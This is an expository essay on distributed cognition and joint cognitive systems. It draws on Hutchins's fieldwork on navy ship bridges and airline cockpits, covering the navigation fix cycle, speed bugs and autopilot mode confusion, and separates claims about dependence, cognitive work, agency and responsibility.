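# Distributed cognition and joint cognitive systems as models of shared human-machine agency

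## People, instruments and agents

Distributed cognition is the view that people, tools and their arrangement can together carry out cognitive work such as remembering or computing. Engineers have a similar idea, the joint cognitive system, in which an analyst treats people and machines as one unit because together they keep control of a process, such as the operation of a reactor or the flight of an aircraft. Both ideas took shape in the 1980s among researchers who had watched skilled crews at work. Some philosophers have since used them to support the broader claims that people and machines act together, and that a group which includes machines may itself be an agent or bear responsibility.

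A navy ship coming into port is the standard example. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* gives a simplified account of how such a ship found its position, based on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's fieldwork. Near land the crew needed a new position every few minutes, and the job took about five people. Two stood at telescopic sights, and each measured the direction, or bearing, of one landmark. They telephoned the bearings to a third, who wrote them in a log. Another crew member, the plotter, drew a line on the chart for each bearing, and the ship was where the lines crossed.

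In Hutchins's account, the team and its instruments together computed the ship's position. Each sailor at a sight supplied one bearing, which only places the ship somewhere along a line. The person with the log did no geometry, and the plotter drew from numbers that other people had measured. Hutchins, quoted by Blomberg, says that each step is "a trivial task for the person who performs it" and that the steps, in the proper order, are the computation. The philosopher Ronald Giere agrees that the whole arrangement produced the position, but he holds that only the plotter, and possibly one or two others, knew it. Hutchins and Giere agree about what everyone on the bridge did, so more observation of the bridge would not resolve their disagreement about whether the whole arrangement knew the position.

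### Four claims

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together four claims:

- **Dependence:** people depend on tools to do their thinking.
- **Cognitive work:** a system of people and tools performs cognitive work.
- **Agency:** that system is an agent.
- **Responsibility:** that system is responsible for what happens.

Each needs more support than the one above it.

Dependence on an instrument is easy to establish, as an example from Hutchins's encyclopedia entry, *Cognition, Distributed*, shows. A navigator knows that the ship has covered 1,500 yards in 3 minutes and wants its speed. An experienced navigator sees at once that it is 15 knots, because a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards and 3 minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so every hundred yards covered in that time counts as one knot. This shortcut doesn't work for 4,000 yards in 7 minutes, but the navigator can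 use a nomogram, a printed sheet with separate scales for distance, time and speed. A straight edge laid across the two known values crosses the third scale at the answer, about 17 knots. Without the sheet, the navigator has to do algebra and can make mistakes that the nomogram rules out.

None of this shows that any thinking took place outside the navigator. The philosopher Robert Rupert accepts that people rely on external props "very heavily, in hitherto unexpected ways", but holds that the cognitive processes are internal. His position, known as embedded cognition, is consistent with the nomogram example.

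The claim about cognitive work depends on what makes a process cognitive. Hutchins starts from computation, which he describes as creating, transforming and passing on representational states. These are physical states that carry information, such as a number in a log or a pencil line on a chart. The person with the nomogram lines up an edge and reads a scale, and this solves a division problem. Hutchins argues that failing to separate the skill from the computation it achieves has caused many difficulties in cognitive science. If solving the problem was cognitive work, and nobody did the division in their head, then the natural candidate for what did the work is the person plus the sheet. However, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two critics whom Blomberg discusses, grant that such systems compute but deny that they think, because they hold that the processes with the marks of cognition all happen,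 as a matter of fact, in brains.

The argument also depends on the unit of analysis, which is what a researcher chooses to describe and explain. Suppose someone writes down twenty groceries and reads the list in the shop. A researcher who studies only the shopper's memory may find it poor, while one who studies the shopper together with the list will find nearly perfect recall. The shopper is using writing and reading to do the job of remembering, without any improvement in memory itself. A researcher can choose the larger unit for good practical reasons without holding that the list is part of a mind. Even someone convinced that all thinking happens inside the head may need to study a person's surroundings to understand that thinking.

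Hutchins follows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's rule that the boundary of the unit should leave out nothing needed for the explanation, which usually means drawing it where little information crosses. Blomberg points out that on the ship itself this rule seems to cut the navigation team in two, because the telephone circuit between the sights and the chart carried little information, in a fixed form. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed cognition*, offer another test, on which the elements of a cognitive process belong together because of what they do for one another, wherever they are. This test keeps the team whole, but it also admits many other organised activities, and a sceptic can fairly ask why psychology should study them when sociology already does.

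### What an agent is

An agent is a being with the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a very broad sense, in which anything that causes a change is an agent, from the narrower sense that philosophers usually mean, which requires intentional action. Rain that wears away a doorstep is an agent only in the broad sense. Suppose you come home and turn on the light, and this alerts a burglar. You did not mean to alert anyone, but alerting the burglar is still something you did, because it resulted from your intentionally turning on the light. The light bulb also helped alert the burglar, but it is not an agent in the narrow sense. The agency claim is worth arguing about only in the narrow sense, since even the ship's anchor is an agent in the broad sense.

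On the standard theory, you are an agent because your beliefs, desires and intentions cause your movements in the right way. Philosophers call such states of mind intentional states, meaning that they are about something. Believing that the shop is still open is an intentional state, and so is hoping that it is. The term is slightly confusing, because an intention is just one kind of intentional state.

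The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* notes that words, pictures and symbols can also be about things when people use them to convey their thoughts. This makes the chart a difficult case. The pencil mark is about the ship's position, but perhaps only because navigators use it that way. Rupert argues that a group with a mind would need its own mental representations, and that public symbols which prompt thoughts in its members do not count.

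Some philosophers hold that it is right to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system wherever doing so yields successful predictions. A bridge team might meet that standard easily. If you suppose that it "wants" to stay in the channel and "believes" that the ship has drifted west, you can predict the next order to the helm. An obvious objection is that you could have predicted the order just as well from what the officers themselves wanted and believed. Most defenders of the standard theory also require the system to have the right internal states, with the right content.

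Hutchins ascribes perception, memory and even confirmation bias (a leaning towards evidence that fits what one already thinks) to the navigation team as a whole. Blomberg concludes that the agency this implies needs a separate argument, because extending the boundary of thinking beyond the skin need not produce a new agent. He tentatively suggests that the case might be stronger for a system that worked on representations none of its members held as their own. Explaining the crew's work member by member would then probably leave something out.

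### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" is even more ambiguous than "agent". Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, distinguishes its main senses using the example of a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. The guest is causally responsible because their movement broke the vase. Causal responsibility does not require a mind, so weather patterns can be causally responsible for a humid summer. The guest is morally responsible if blame is fitting, for example because they hit the vase out of malice. Legal responsibility concerns what a court can impose, such as compensation or a penalty. Tognazzini adds role responsibility, the duties that come with a position, such as those of a parent. A ship's captain has duties of this kind before anything has gone wrong.

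A person can help to cause damage without being to blame for it, like someone knocked into a vase by a running child in Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009). The law can also convict people who are not morally to blame. Under a British drugs statute of 1964, people who possessed a listed drug were guilty of an offence even if they reasonably believed it was baking powder. Duff also separates having to answer for something from being liable to blame for it. If I drive into your parked car, I owe you an explanation straight away, but that explanation may clear me of blame.

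Most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012): a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. Being an agent is not enough to meet them. A cat that stalks and kills a bird is plausibly an agent, but people don't hold it morally responsible for the death. Proving that the bridge team was an agent would therefore not settle whether anyone could fairly blame the team itself, as distinct from its members.

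The order of the four claims therefore holds only where "responsible" means morally responsible. A storm can be causally responsible for a wreck, and a legislature can make an organisation pay for damage without settling whether it has beliefs. Someone who says after an accident that "the system was responsible" may mean only that the causes were spread across it, which is often true and doesn't require the system to be a group agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty, the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to an outcome that it is hard to say who was responsible for what. Its classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s through a combination of software errors, inadequate testing, poor follow-up of accident reports and other failings. The entry also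 discusses the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. An inquiry's difficulty in finding the right person to blame does not show that the system as a whole is to blame.

### Two research traditions

Distributed cognition began with Hutchins, who in the early 1980s was a civilian psychologist at a US Navy research centre in San Diego. In November 1980 he was aboard a ship to study how its engineers ran the steam plant, and he went up to the navigation bridge for his last few hours. The main navigation project started in 1984, and the field took its present name in the mid-1980s. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, recalls that he set out to study the thinking of individuals in natural settings, and saw only after his first period at sea how much the social distribution of the work mattered. He was writing against a psychology of the isolated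 individual. Laboratory researchers studied people away from their usual tools and colleagues, and researchers in his own field, cognitive anthropology, asked what a person has to know and assumed that the knowledge was inside that person. The idea had older roots, including the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky's argument that each higher mental function appears first between people and only later within the child.

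Cognitive systems engineering came from Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who had worked together since 1979, according to Bade (2008), in *Cognitive systems*. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that year, which Woods and Hollnagel call a "fundamental surprise" in *Anomaly response*, led researchers in several countries to look again at how teams of operators handle emergencies. Hollnagel and Woods's founding paper, *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999), first appeared in 1983. In it they criticized human factors, the field that fits equipment to the people who use it, for describing operator and machine separately and then dividing the work between them. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts had proposed asking which functions humans should perform and which machines should, and engineers later listed what each is better at. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human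 factors’*, trace this approach to a view of the worker as one more component, and an unreliable one. They also recall a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When designers automate as much as they can, the operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate and the job of watching the automation. Handing a task to a machine therefore changes the work that remains, and Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, accordingly gives the joint cognitive system, rather than the operator or the machine, as the field's basic unit of analysis.

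The engineers did not make all four claims. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods held that a decision system is "not merely the sum of its parts, human and machine", but he also assumed that the human user of a decision aid has responsibility for the outcome. He worried that the user might have responsibility without real authority. Someone who can only accept or reject a machine's answer may come to reject everything, or may stop overriding it because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. Woods thus made the joint system the unit of design and left the responsibility with a person. Baxter uses the engineers' word "co-agency" to mean that analysts have to consider human and machine together, which is a much weaker claim than that the pair has beliefs and goals of its own. In a passage that Bade cites, Hollnagel and Woods wrote that in practice the purpose of a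 joint system is often identical to that of its human part, though they allowed that larger entities such as organisations may be seen as having their own purposes.

Both traditions remain in use. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) draws on them to criticise current models of automation for assuming that one human works with one machine, when responding to wildfires and pandemics involves many teams and a lot of equipment.

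### Which evidence bears on which claim

Field observation is good evidence for dependence, and it can trace how a bearing became a line on a chart. It supports the claim about cognitive work only when combined with an account of what cognition is, as the dispute between Hutchins and Giere shows. Experiments can test whether a person and a machine together do better or worse than either alone. A difference is a reason to study the combination, but it is not evidence that the combination has goals. The main support for claims about agency has to come from philosophical argument, with observations as premises. Accident inquiries mostly establish causal responsibility, using recordings and witnesses' memories. Court rulings and records of legal oversight show whom the law held responsible and what duties it imposed, but not whether anyone deserved the blame, which is a moral question.

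## What observers saw on a ship's bridge

The idea that a navigation team computes a ship's position rests on fieldwork that Hutchins did aboard US Navy ships. His job at a Navy laboratory helped him get aboard, and his experience navigating racing yachts let him follow the work as it happened. On his first visit to a bridge, in 1980, he wrote down all 61 engine and helm commands given over 75 minutes as the ship came in to dock. When the main project began, he and his colleague Colleen Seifert kept much fuller records. *Learning from Error* (Seifert and Hutchins, 1989) reports their observations of teams on several ships. The researchers took notes on every ship, made long audio recordings on two, and recorded sound and video on another. The dialogue in Hutchins's book comes from audio recordings of real events, though he changed the names of the ship and the sailors.

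One person usually does all the navigation. When a ship enters or leaves port, or otherwise has little room to manoeuvre, the calculations can be too much for one person, and a team takes over. Hutchins's book centres on a helicopter carrier, which he calls the USS Palau, making its way through San Diego harbour. According to *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), its navigation team had up to ten members and usually fixed the ship's position every three minutes.

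### The fix cycle

A fix begins when a member of the team announces the moment over the telephone circuit. An observer stands on each side of the ship with an alidade, a telescopic sight mounted above a compass scale. A gyrocompass, which uses a spinning wheel to find true north, keeps the scale lined up with north as the ship turns. Suppose one landmark is a water tower seven degrees clockwise from north. The observer turns the sight until the tower is behind the hairline, reads 007 from the scale and says it into the telephone. The recorder, on the bridge, writes 007 in the bearing log and repeats it aloud. The plotter takes a hoey, a kind of protractor with a movable arm, sets the arm to seven degrees from the chart's north and draws a line through the printed symbol for the tower. The observers take bearings on two more landmarks in the same round, and the plotter's three lines cross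 to form a small triangle, which marks the ship's position.

By this point the direction of the tower has been, in turn, an angle between a telescope and a compass scale, a spoken number, ink in the log, the angle of the hoey's arm, and a pencil line. Hutchins counts each of these physical forms as a representational state, and the passing of the bearing from one to the next as the computation. An observer may treat 007 as a string of digits, which the plotter then turns back into a direction.

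This way of describing the work applies equally to marks, sounds and thoughts, so Hutchins could follow a bearing through the whole team without a theory of what was going on inside anyone's head. It also makes mistakes easy to locate. If the recorder writes 070 instead of 007, the log entry makes the plotted position wrong, even if the plotter makes no mistakes.

Meanwhile, one team member measures the depth of water under the ship, and others take radar and satellite readings to compare with the visual fix. The navigator and an assistant supervise, mostly by looking at the chart and the logs. According to Keller and Bazerman's symposium, even the senior people, who may understand every job, are never aware of everything happening at a given moment.

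Splitting the job among several people also creates problems that a lone navigator does not have. As the ship moves, the bearing of a landmark straight ahead hardly changes, but the bearing of one on the beam, off to the side, changes quickly. At 10 knots a ship covers about 55 yards in ten seconds, enough to shift the bearing of a tower 1,000 yards away on the beam by about three degrees. It therefore makes sense to deal with the beam landmark first. That instruction is clear to one person, but when two observers share a telephone line, "first" could mean the first to read the scale or the first to speak. An observer who waits for a turn to speak before taking the reading will report an accurate bearing for the wrong moment. Hutchins describes the team's failure to separate reading from reporting, and argues from this episode that ideas which organise one person's actions often don't work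 for a group's.

### How a rule replaces a calculation

The three-minute rule converts 1,500 yards in three minutes into 15 knots. With two fixes three minutes apart, the plotter measures the distance between them in yards and drops the last two digits, instead of dividing 0.75 nautical miles by 0.05 hours. The rule assumes a nautical mile is 2,000 yards, when it is nearer 2,025, but the error here is only about a fifth of a knot.

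The rule works because the team takes its fixes every three minutes. If the fixes were four minutes apart, the plotter would have to divide by about 133, which is harder. Part of the calculation is therefore built into the team's timetable, and whoever first worked out the rule did the rest long before the ship left port. Hutchins describes this as distributing computation through time. He includes the chart as another example, since surveyors had already measured the positions of the landmarks and the bridge team didn't need to measure them again.

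AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a chapter that Hutchins published in 1990, quotes him as saying that such tools "transform the task the person has to do". He rejects the idea that they amplify the mind as a megaphone amplifies a voice. A plotter who uses the three-minute rule, for example, no longer has to do any division. The person needs different skills, usually ones that people find easy, such as reading a scale or lining up an edge.

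### When the gyrocompass failed

When an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass as the ship was entering harbour, the team found out how much work it had been saving them. The observers could still sight landmarks, but the scales under their sights no longer showed directions from true north. They could only measure relative bearings, which are angles from the ship's bow. To draw a line on the chart, someone now had to use the magnetic compass to work out the true bearing.

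A magnetic compass has two errors. Iron in the ship pulls the needle aside by an amount called deviation, which changes with the ship's heading. In addition, magnetic north and true north are in different directions, and the angle between them at a given place is called variation. Navigators add both corrections when they are to the east and subtract them when they are to the west. The full sum is:

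true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Suppose the compass heading is 325 degrees, the deviation is 3 degrees east, the variation is 14 degrees east, and the water tower is 25 degrees to the right of the bow. These add up to 367 degrees. Subtracting the 360 degrees of a full circle gives a bearing of 007, which an observer could have read off the scale an hour earlier.

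None of this is hard, but the team had to do it for three landmarks in every fix, on a moving ship with no engineering help to count on. They could also get the sum wrong, for example by leaving out a correction or adding it twice. Each bearing takes three additions, so a fix takes nine. The first three terms add up to the ship's true heading (342 degrees in the example), which is the same for all three landmarks as long as the ship isn't turning. Working out the heading once and then adding each relative bearing to it takes only five additions. But addition gives the same total in any order, so the formula doesn't determine who should add which numbers, or in what order.

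Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that the team searched rather chaotically, trying different ways to do the calculation and divide it among themselves, before settling into a stable arrangement. Some of the changes seem to have come from deliberate thought, but the division of labour came about without it, as each person adjusted to the apparent demands of their own part of the job.

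The recorder and the plotter could develop a division of labour without either of them proposing it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the recorder has a free moment before the next bearing arrives, adds two of the numbers already in hand and passes on the subtotal. The plotter, who now has less to add, starts waiting for the subtotal. The recorder notices the wait and starts producing the subtotal every time, though each of them is only trying to keep up.

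The team's arrangement looked to Hutchins like one a designer would have been pleased with. He concludes that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself" before any of the participants discovered it, although they may have understood it afterwards. The record of who did which sum, and when, can show that the work settled into a pattern before anyone described the pattern aloud. It is weaker evidence that nobody had thought of it, because an audio recording misses anything a busy sailor noticed but did not say.

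The word "discovered" may also suggest too much. People who take the shortest way across a lawn wear a path into the grass, often a better one than the architect laid, without anyone needing to plan it. Nobody concludes from this that the walkers are jointly an agent. The navigation team was far more organised than the walkers, and its members shared a goal, but the way its new arrangement came about is not by itself evidence of a group mind.

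### Overlapping knowledge and mistakes

A team can only reorganise itself like this if its members understand more than their own jobs. This overlap in knowledge also helps them correct ordinary mistakes. All the teams that Seifert and Hutchins observed did their work satisfactorily, yet the recordings revealed "surprisingly high rates of error". Team members noticed and corrected virtually all of these errors, so someone who saw only the finished chart would not have suspected there were many.

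Seifert and Hutchins list four things a person needs to catch an error. The first is access, the ability to see or hear the error or some sign of it. The person must also know enough about the job to recognise the error, and must be paying attention. The fourth is perspective, because people who use a number for different purposes notice different things about it. An observer who thinks of 007 as three digits may not notice that a report of 070 is wrong, but the plotter has to lay the hoey on the chart, where a line more than sixty degrees out is hard to miss.

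The chart also helps the plotter catch errors. Two lines give a position even if one of them is wrong, because any two lines that are not parallel cross somewhere. With a third line, an error in any one bearing makes the triangle bigger, so the plotter can see that something is wrong just by plotting the fix.

The order in which Navy crew members learn these jobs also helps the team diagnose errors, apparently by accident. Novices start at the sights and move on to recording and plotting as they gain experience, the same order in which the team handles a bearing. Whoever receives a bad bearing has therefore usually done the job that produced it and can often guess what went wrong.

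In an example from Seifert and Hutchins, a novice had to work out at noon, with the ship due west of the harbour entrance, how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. He measured off four hours' travel from the harbour entrance and marked the spot. If the ship was making 10 knots and was already 20 miles out, his mark would be 40 miles out, and the ship would get there at 1400 with a four-hour trip home ahead of it. To be back on time, it would have to turn around at 1300, 30 miles out. A more experienced quartermaster who was watching saw what the novice had done and objected that the ship couldn't go that far west. The novice had solved a familiar problem, how far a ship can travel in four hours, instead of the one he had been asked to solve.

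The quartermaster could step in because he could see the chart. Hutchins calls the part of the work that a person can see or hear their horizon of observation. A wider horizon helps people catch more errors but also exposes them to more distraction. Overlapping knowledge requires the Navy to train people for jobs they are not doing. Some ships assign a qualified navigator, called the evaluator, to watch the process without taking part in it. This makes errors more likely to be noticed, but it occupies a skilled person who could have been doing the calculations. People under the stress of a heavy workload make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for other people's. Seifert and Hutchins say they know of no way to quantify these trade-offs.

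### How a group locks in a mistake

Hutchins (2020), in *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence*, a passage reprinted from the 1995 book, argues that more communication would not always help a team, even if teams catch errors because their members can see and hear one another. He based the argument on a computer simulation that modeled each member of a group as a small network forming an interpretation of a situation.

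The networks were constraint satisfaction networks. Smart, Sycara and Richardson explain the idea with a medical example in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition Using a Computational Model of Cognitive Dissonance*. Each node stands for a belief, such as that the patient has swollen lymph nodes or that the infection is bacterial. Beliefs that support each other have positive links, so when one becomes more active, the other does too. Conflicting beliefs, such as "bacterial" and "viral", have negative links and lower each other's activity. Starting from initial evidence, the network repeatedly passes activity along its links until it settles on a set of beliefs that fit together.

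A network like this has a built-in confirmation bias. Once it has settled, the active beliefs reinforce one another and suppress their rivals, so a new piece of contrary evidence has little effect. The interpretation it settles on depends on the pattern of links, the evidence that reaches it and how active each belief was at the start. Networks that differ in any of these, and that do not communicate, will often arrive at different interpretations. Each network may be slow to change its interpretation, but the group as a whole covers more than one possibility.

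Hutchins then connected the networks, so that activity in one affected the others. Smart and colleagues report that when the networks could communicate from the beginning, the group usually showed more extreme confirmation bias than isolated networks did. Each network's interpretation depended on its neighbours as well as the evidence, and the neighbours often had more influence. Hutchins also varied how persuasive the networks were, meaning how strongly one could influence another. As he increased this, groups of networks moved more quickly to one interpretation or the other, and then barely responded to anything new.

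Suppose two officers are unsure whether a light belongs to a ship that is coming towards them. One leans slightly towards thinking it is going away and says so, which sways the other. The first officer then hears a colleague agree and becomes more confident, although the agreement adds no new information about the light. If each had decided separately before they spoke, their agreement would have been stronger evidence, and disagreement would have given them a reason to look again.

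Restricting communication does not solve the problem on its own. *Communications’ Role in Hierarchy*, another passage reprinted in Hutchins (2020), describes a group in which one network has the authority to decide for the rest. If the others cannot reach it, their different interpretations have no effect, and the group's decision is one individual's decision. Hutchins mentions a real ship collision in which someone in the group had interpreted the situation correctly, but that interpretation never reached the person in charge. When the others can report to the authority but not to one another, the authority follows the overall weight of their reports and can change its interpretation as that weight shifts.

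The fix cycle partly resembles this last arrangement. Observers on opposite sides of the ship each report a bearing, and the plotter combines them. The triangle is a useful check only because the bearings are independent. An observer who knew where the plotter expected the line to fall might nudge a doubtful reading towards it, and the triangle would then be small but in the wrong place. Seifert and Hutchins noticed this problem when they considered giving observers a full compass display to help them spot implausible readings. The display would probably help observers catch some mistakes, but knowing which readings are plausible may also lead them to see what they expect.

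How far the simulation applies to people is uncertain. Hutchins answers only "Perhaps" to the question of whether communication in a real group could ever be rich enough to cause this kind of failure. He cites a 1982 experiment by Robert Buckhout, in which groups of witnesses to a crime produced fuller descriptions of the suspect than individuals did, but with significantly more false details. This result is consistent with the simulation but does not test its claims about timing. Later work on a different family of models, which represent communities of researchers, gives another reason for caution. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, shows that the benefits of sparser communication in some well-known models disappear when the settings are changed. Hutchins's simulation gives good reason to doubt that more communication is always better, but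 it cannot be used to work out how much is too much on a real bridge.

### The limits of the fieldwork

Fieldwork of this kind is very good evidence of how people do a job. A manual would not have shown that the actual division of labour on the bridge looked little like the official one, or that people regularly helped with tasks that were not theirs. Recordings also let a researcher return to the same events with new questions. Years later, Hutchins digitised his videos for *Robust Embodied Navigation*, to study whether the way navigators use their bodies helps the team cope with disturbances. His basic description also has some outside support. In a mariners' forum thread, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a reader who was on Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987 writes that Hutchins's 1990 chapter clearly explains what he saw there. The reader adds that the chapter leaves out a second team,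 which plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time in the combat information center (CIC), the room where a warship's crew gathers sensor data and decides how to respond. Another reader points out that the book does mention this team.

The fieldwork is much weaker as a source of numbers. The error rate is given only as "surprisingly high," so nobody can say whether these teams made more mistakes than a lone navigator would, or caught a larger share of them. The observers were also most likely to notice errors that someone on the team noticed, and everyone could have missed a wrong bearing that happened to produce a neat triangle.

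A few Navy teams also cannot represent all navigators. *The American Practical Navigator*, a standard navigation manual, explains that civilian ships nearly always have fewer people to do the work. A civilian navigator often takes the bearings and plots them immediately, without a recorder or a bearing log. The geometry is the same, but most of the telephone calls, handovers and mutual checking that Hutchins studied are missing. Researchers have to observe other kinds of crew, such as the airline pilots he studied next, to find out whether his findings apply to them.

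The observer also partly decides where to draw the line around the system. In his contribution to Keller and Bazerman's symposium, the sociologist Bruno Latour, who greatly admired the book, complained that Hutchins had drawn the line too narrowly. Latour argued that engineers and cartographers had put some of the landmarks at the harbour mouth because of the map. That made them as much a part of the navigation system as the hoey, though Hutchins wrote as if they were simply there. Latour also remarked that Hutchins conceived of cognition so broadly that it seemed to have no limits. Both points concern choices that Hutchins brought to his observations, and watching the crew could not have shown that those choices were right.

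Watching the crew could not settle whether the team thinks, let alone whether it is an agent. Latour took Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* to show that thinking is a property of the navigation team, so that no sailor could properly say "I compute". But a reader who believes that only the individual sailors think can accept every line of the book's transcripts.

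## What observers saw in airliner cockpits

After his work on ships, Hutchins spent six years studying airline crews. He was a qualified commercial pilot and flew as an observer on more than 100 flights. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), he used the method he had developed on the ship's bridge, following representational states from one physical form to the next. He studied a small task that crews carry out before every landing, using the example of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet with two pilots.

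### Why a landing jet has several minimum speeds

A wing shaped for fast flight can't produce enough lift at low speed. Below a certain speed it stalls, meaning the aircraft suddenly loses lift and drops, which is very dangerous near the ground. To fly slowly, pilots extend the slats, normally at the front edge of the wing, and the flaps, normally at the back. These enlarge the wing and change its shape so that it stalls at a lower speed. Each slat and flap setting has its own minimum manoeuvring speed, which leaves a safe margin above the stall.

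The crew can't extend all the flaps and slats early, because fast-moving air puts heavy loads on them. Airline manuals tell pilots to wait until the aircraft is close to the minimum speed, so each change has to come at about the right moment. The landing speed has to be low enough for the aircraft to stop on the runway, but high enough for the pilots to keep control and climb away if they abandon the landing. All these speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so a crew can't learn one set and use it on every flight.

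### From the weight gauge to the airspeed dial

The crew works out the speeds about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still little else to do. One pilot flies the aircraft, and the other reads its weight from a gauge on the instrument panel. In Hutchins's example, the gauge reads 121,600 pounds, so the second pilot turns to the card for 122,000 pounds in a booklet that usually has one card for every 2,000 pounds. That card lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, 177 knots with only the slats out, and 152 knots with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees is 128 knots.

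The second pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot then slides four markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of their own airspeed dial. Later, as the aircraft slows and the needle nears a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting, and the second pilot moves the handle to the matching label.

On the final approach, the pilots use a fifth marker, the orange "salmon bug", which shows the target speed. At 500 feet the second pilot might call "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", meaning the aircraft is four knots above the target speed and descending at 700 feet per minute. The pilot flying can listen to this while looking elsewhere.

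The second pilot must also speak up whenever the speed is more than five knots off target. Hutchins found that pilots had an easier way to check this than subtracting one number from the other. The base of the salmon bug covers about ten knots on the scale, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target. He asked an engineer who had written the specifications for the Boeing 757 and 767 airspeed indicator about the base, and learned that the specifications didn't state its width. On the drawings it just fitted between two large marks on the scale, so that the bug would be easy to find without hiding more than one of them. The designers had not anticipated that pilots would use it to measure speed differences.

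### In what sense the cockpit remembers

Hutchins calls this whole process the cockpit's memory, because the crew creates a representation, keeps it, and uses it later to organise what they do. This memory can include information that neither pilot remembers. If both pilots had forgotten the second speed on the card ten minutes after setting the bugs, they could still extend the flaps at the right time, because both dials would have a marker at 177.

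Without the bugs, a pilot would have to remember the number 177, read the needle and compare the two. With them, the pilot only has to see whether the needle is near the marker. The pilot still has to know which wing setting goes with which bug, because the dial doesn't show this. Since judging the needle's position replaces some of what the pilot would otherwise have to remember, Hutchins objects to calling the bugs a memory aid, much as he denied that navigation tools amplify the mind.

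Hutchins suspected that pilots also remember some of the speeds in the ordinary way, but he couldn't tell from his observations how well or for how long. So the cockpit may retain speeds its pilots have forgotten, but he didn't measure this. As on the ship, a sceptic can accept the whole description and still hold that only the people remember, because Hutchins uses the cockpit's "memory" to mean the saving and later use of information.

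The arrangement is good at catching copying mistakes. If one pilot sets a bug to 172 instead of 177, the two dials will disagree, and the checklist before landing requires both pilots to compare them. Comparing the dials would not reveal that the wrong card had been chosen, because both would match the card and each other. But the card also has the weight printed on it and usually sits just below the weight gauge, so a pilot can easily compare the two weights.

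Most of these checks need a second pilot. A pilot flying alone could still use the bugs to avoid reading the scale, but would have no one to repeat the speeds, compare dials or call out deviations. Anyone proposing to fly airliners with one pilot therefore has to explain who or what will do this checking.

The paper gives little information about how often the checks work. Hutchins never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, but he gives no count of smaller errors. His account is also a composite, based on airline manuals and informed by his observations, because he thought the technical detail of a real flight would overwhelm readers who didn't fly.

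### What a crew leaves unsaid

*Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (1996), by Hutchins and Tove Klausen, analyses a recording of one flight by a three-person crew in a simulator. It follows what happened when air traffic control cleared the aircraft to climb to a new altitude. The whole crew could hear the controller on the radio, so nobody had to pass on the message. Reading the clearance back gave the controller a chance to correct it and the rest of the crew a second chance to hear it. The crew also set the new altitude on an alerting device, which kept the number visible after the radio exchange ended.

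The crew could leave a lot unsaid because their training had given them similar expectations about what would happen next. Suppose a first officer remarks that the aircraft is nearly at its assigned altitude, and the captain immediately asks the controller for a higher one. The first officer hasn't asked the captain to do anything, but the captain knows that the flight plan calls for a higher altitude and that the aircraft will soon have to level off, and takes the remark as a reason to call.

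A transcript of this exchange would be good evidence of who spoke, in what order, and which controls they touched. It would be weaker evidence of what the captain understood, since the captain might have been about to call anyway. One recording also cannot show how often crews say so little without a problem resulting. Two pilots who wrongly assume that they agree may say as little as two who do agree.

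### When the autopilot changes mode

Much of the equipment in newer cockpits can change its own settings, unlike a speed bug, which stays where the pilot puts it. In these "glass cockpits", where screens replace many of the dials, a flight management system can steer the aircraft along a route the pilots have programmed. The system has many modes, and the same input can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot is wrong about which mode the system is in. It often leads to an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something the crew didn't expect.

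The system may change mode because a pilot presses a button, because the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or because the current mode is about to make it fly too fast or too slowly. Pilots therefore have to keep track of changes that none of them made. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) used a survey, observations of training and an experiment to study how well pilots do this.

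The survey went to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds of them agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages may not hold for the whole airline, and the descriptions of particular incidents are more informative.

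In one of these, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew leveled off but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent beginning, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots had worked out why and started the descent themselves, the aircraft was well above its planned path. The computer then used a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

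Sarter and Woods next watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300, over fifteen simulator sessions, and saw the same kinds of difficulty. They used their findings to design the experiment. Twenty airline pilots, fourteen with experience of the aircraft and six finishing their training, each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco with an instructor in the other seat. Fewer than six had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse in situations that rarely come up.

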